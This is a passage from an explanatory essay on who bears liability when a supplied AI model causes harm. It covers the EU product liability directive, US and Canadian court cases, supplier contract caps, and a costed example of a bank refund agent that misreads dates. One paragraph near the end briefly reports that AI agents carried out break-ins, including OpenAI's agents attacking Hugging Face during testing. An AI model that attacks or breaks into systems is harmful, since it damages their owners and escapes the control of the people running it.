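Proving a defect in a model would be hard for a patient, but the directive helps. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include a laboratory's internal tests that the builder may never have seen. If the company refuses, the court may presume that the product was defective. The court may also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that her claim is likely to be right.

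The laboratory has two relevant defences. It isn't liable if the defect came from the builder's design of the agent or from the builder's instructions. In many countries it can also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. That defence might cover a hidden defect in a model, but not a date error that an afternoon of testing would have revealed. The standard is what the best available methods could have found, so a laboratory can't use this defence just because it tested too little to find the defect.

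According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), the manufacturer remains responsible for faulty updates, and for failing to supply security updates, as long as it controls the software. A laboratory that runs the model on its own computers keeps that control as long as anybody uses the model.

EU countries have to write the directive into national law, and they are moving at different speeds. Hesse (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's new law applies from December 9. In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on November 12, but Januschewsky found that five days before the deadline, the government still hadn't sent parliament a bill. An injured person generally can't sue a private company directly under a directive, so courts in a country that is late would have to apply its existing law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as they can.

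### Two US cases and a Canadian one

The United States has no federal law like the directive, so claims against AI suppliers depend on older statutes and how courts interpret them. In Mobley v. Workday, a job applicant sued a company whose software screened applications for many employers. A federal court in California ruled in July 2024 that his discrimination claims could go ahead. It reasoned that Workday could be the employers' agent in the legal sense because they had delegated part of their traditional role, rejecting candidates, to its software.

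The refund vendor also rejects people on another firm's behalf. But the ruling rests on discrimination laws that also apply to an employer's agents, and it only allowed the case to continue. The ruling would not help a customer with an ordinary fee dispute.

In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued after her son, who had used a chatbot app, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the app's maker and against Google, which she accused of supplying the underlying model and helping build it into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the app was defective.

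The claim against Google depended on a general rule that a component maker can be liable if its component is defective or if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into a defective product. A laboratory that helps a vendor design an agent therefore takes on more legal risk than one that only rents out a model. That risk may discourage the close cooperation that would make agents safer.

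Since January 2026, California has also barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or that others share the blame.

The decided case closest to the refused refund is Moffatt v. Air Canada, in which the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. The airline refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages, without needing to know who had built the chatbot or why it had been wrong.

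Product liability would usually help the bank's American customers no more than it would in the EU, because it generally doesn't cover purely financial losses. They would rely on their account agreement and on consumer law. A 2010 federal statute prohibits unfair, deceptive and abusive practices in consumer finance, both by banks and by firms that provide important services to them. If the agent wrongly refused thousands of refunds, a regulator might therefore be able to act against the vendor as well as the bank.

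### What suppliers' contracts cover

The firms can divide the cost among themselves by contract, and model suppliers write contracts that leave most of it with their customers. The standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 have a similar structure:

- *Indemnity.* The supplier defends the customer if someone claims that the model or its output infringes copyright or a similar right. This doesn't extend to wrong answers.
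- *Liability cap.* Each side's liability is generally no more than the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and excludes indirect losses such as lost profits.
- *Responsibility for outputs.* The customer has to judge whether the outputs are good enough for its purpose.

Separate usage policies restrict what customers may do. OpenAI's policy from late 2025 prohibits automating "high-stakes decisions" in areas such as finance without human review. A €35 refund is probably not high-stakes, but a vendor that hopes to recover any losses from the laboratory should get written confirmation. Suppliers change these terms often, and large customers can negotiate their own.

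The copyright indemnity shows that suppliers will accept a risk they understand and control, in this case the risk from what went into the training data. They are less willing to insure against wrong answers because they don't know whether a customer is using the model to refund fees or schedule surgery.

Banks also write protective terms. JPMorgan Chase has warned that customers who give their login details to their own agents will bear the resulting losses, according to ActuIA. The refund agent is different because the bank chose it and the customer had no say.

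The liability terms also have to be consistent across the contracts. The bank can claim only from the vendor, and the vendor only from the laboratory, with a separate liability cap in each contract. If the vendor promises the bank unlimited compensation but can recover almost nothing from the laboratory, the bank's compensation depends on what the vendor can pay from its own funds.

### The refused refund

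In the Irish customer's case, the legal position of the three firms is roughly this:

| | Main regulatory duty | Does it owe her money? | Cost between the firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Inform the vendor about the model's limitations | Probably not: her loss is only financial and she has no contract with it | At most the liability cap, if it broke its contract |
| Vendor | Ensure that customers know they are dealing with AI | Probably not, for the same reasons | Whatever it promised the bank |
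| Bank | Follow the banking rules on charges and complaints | Yes: the €35, and anything that national law adds | Whatever it can't recover |

The bank owes her the money because it took a fee it had no right to, whatever the reason for the refusal. She needs to prove only that the charge was wrong, and can ignore the model, the vendor, and the AI Act.

The bank owed the €35 from the start, so it isn't really a cost of the defect either. The cost comes from finding everyone else the defect affected. If the agent refuses half of its 100,000 complaints a year, staff would have to reread 50,000 letters. At five minutes each, that takes about 4,170 hours, or $167,000 at $40 an hour. If the vendor pays the laboratory three cents per complaint, the laboratory's liability is capped at $3,000.

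Information from the laboratory about the model's error could save the bank far more than it could recover under the cap. If the laboratory reports that the model misreads only dates written day first, software can pick out the letters that contain one. If one letter in 20 does, staff would have 2,500 letters to reread, which would take 208 hours and cost about $8,300.

Who should bear this cost depends on what the firms had told each other. If the laboratory had guaranteed that its model read dates correctly in either order, it broke its guarantee. If the laboratory had stated that it assumed unambiguous dates, and the vendor let the agent accept any format, the vendor failed to meet that condition. If the vendor had told the bank not to use the agent outside the US before testing foreign date formats, the bank is responsible. If none of them had written anything about dates, as seems most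 likely, the cost stays with the bank and the lawyers argue about what "good enough" means. The list of assumptions and guarantees that an assessor needs would therefore also provide the evidence to settle the dispute.

### Should more responsibility move upstream?

In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, Staes-Polet (2025) argues that everyone in the chain has a role, but that model providers bear a particular responsibility because of their resources and technical expertise. There is also an economic argument for this when the defect is in the model. Suppose 500 firms use the model, a defect would cost each of them $167,000, and a $1 million check would cut the chance of such a defect by five percentage points.

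| Who pays for the check | Expected saving to that firm | Worth $1 million? |
|---|---|---|
| One bank | $8,350 | No |
| The laboratory, liable up to $3,000 per customer | $75,000 | No |
| The laboratory, liable for the full cost | About $4.2 million | Yes |

The check is clearly worthwhile for the 500 firms together, yet with the usual cap no single firm has a financial reason to pay for it. The firms could pay $2,000 each, but they would have to find one another and persuade the laboratory to let an assessor in. (Laboratories also care about their reputation and about fines, so the table understates their incentive.)

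According to Stanciuc, Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, made a similar case in an October debate there, comparing harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people would hold the manufacturer liable. The comparison suits the clinic's patient better than the bank's customer, because a charger has one use, while the model's maker didn't know whether anyone would use it to read dates on complaints.

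The recent break-ins by AI agents have strengthened calls for liability, but we can learn little from them about supplied models. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that the debate now includes harm during testing, before commercial deployment. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had both built the model and run the test, so there was no separate deployer to share responsibility.

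On the other side, Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member of the Parliament, said in the same debate that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. That is unconvincing for the refund agent, because the Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet and probably won't cover the agent when they do, and no part of the Act entitles the customer to her money back.

Schnurr's concern about suppliers withdrawing is more serious. A laboratory that is liable for every wrong answer would have to charge all its customers for the riskiest uses, or ban those uses. It also can't see or control what a deployer connects to the model. As calculated earlier, strong containment can make a bad model much less harmful, and only the vendor and the bank can provide it. If the laboratory paid for every loss, the bank would have less reason to cap its payments or hold refunds overnight.

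Those are good reasons to keep the bank responsible to its customers, but they don't justify a $3,000 cap on the laboratory's liability for breaking a specific promise about the model. A better division would make the laboratory pay when the model fails to meet its guarantees under the assumptions it stated, and leave the firms that chose how to use the model responsible for everything else. Laboratories might respond by guaranteeing nothing, so the law would have to require a minimum of disclosure.

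The July amendment to the AI Act includes a version of that minimum, a duty to share known limitations and failure modes, but it binds the first provider of a system that someone else turns into a high-risk one. It doesn't require the laboratory to tell the vendor of an ordinary refund agent the same things. The AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms for suppliers to high-risk systems, which the vendor could copy even though its agent isn't high-risk. If the laboratory accepts only one additional clause, the vendor should ask for prompt notice of known failures, since that notice would have saved the bank in this example about $159,000 of rereading.
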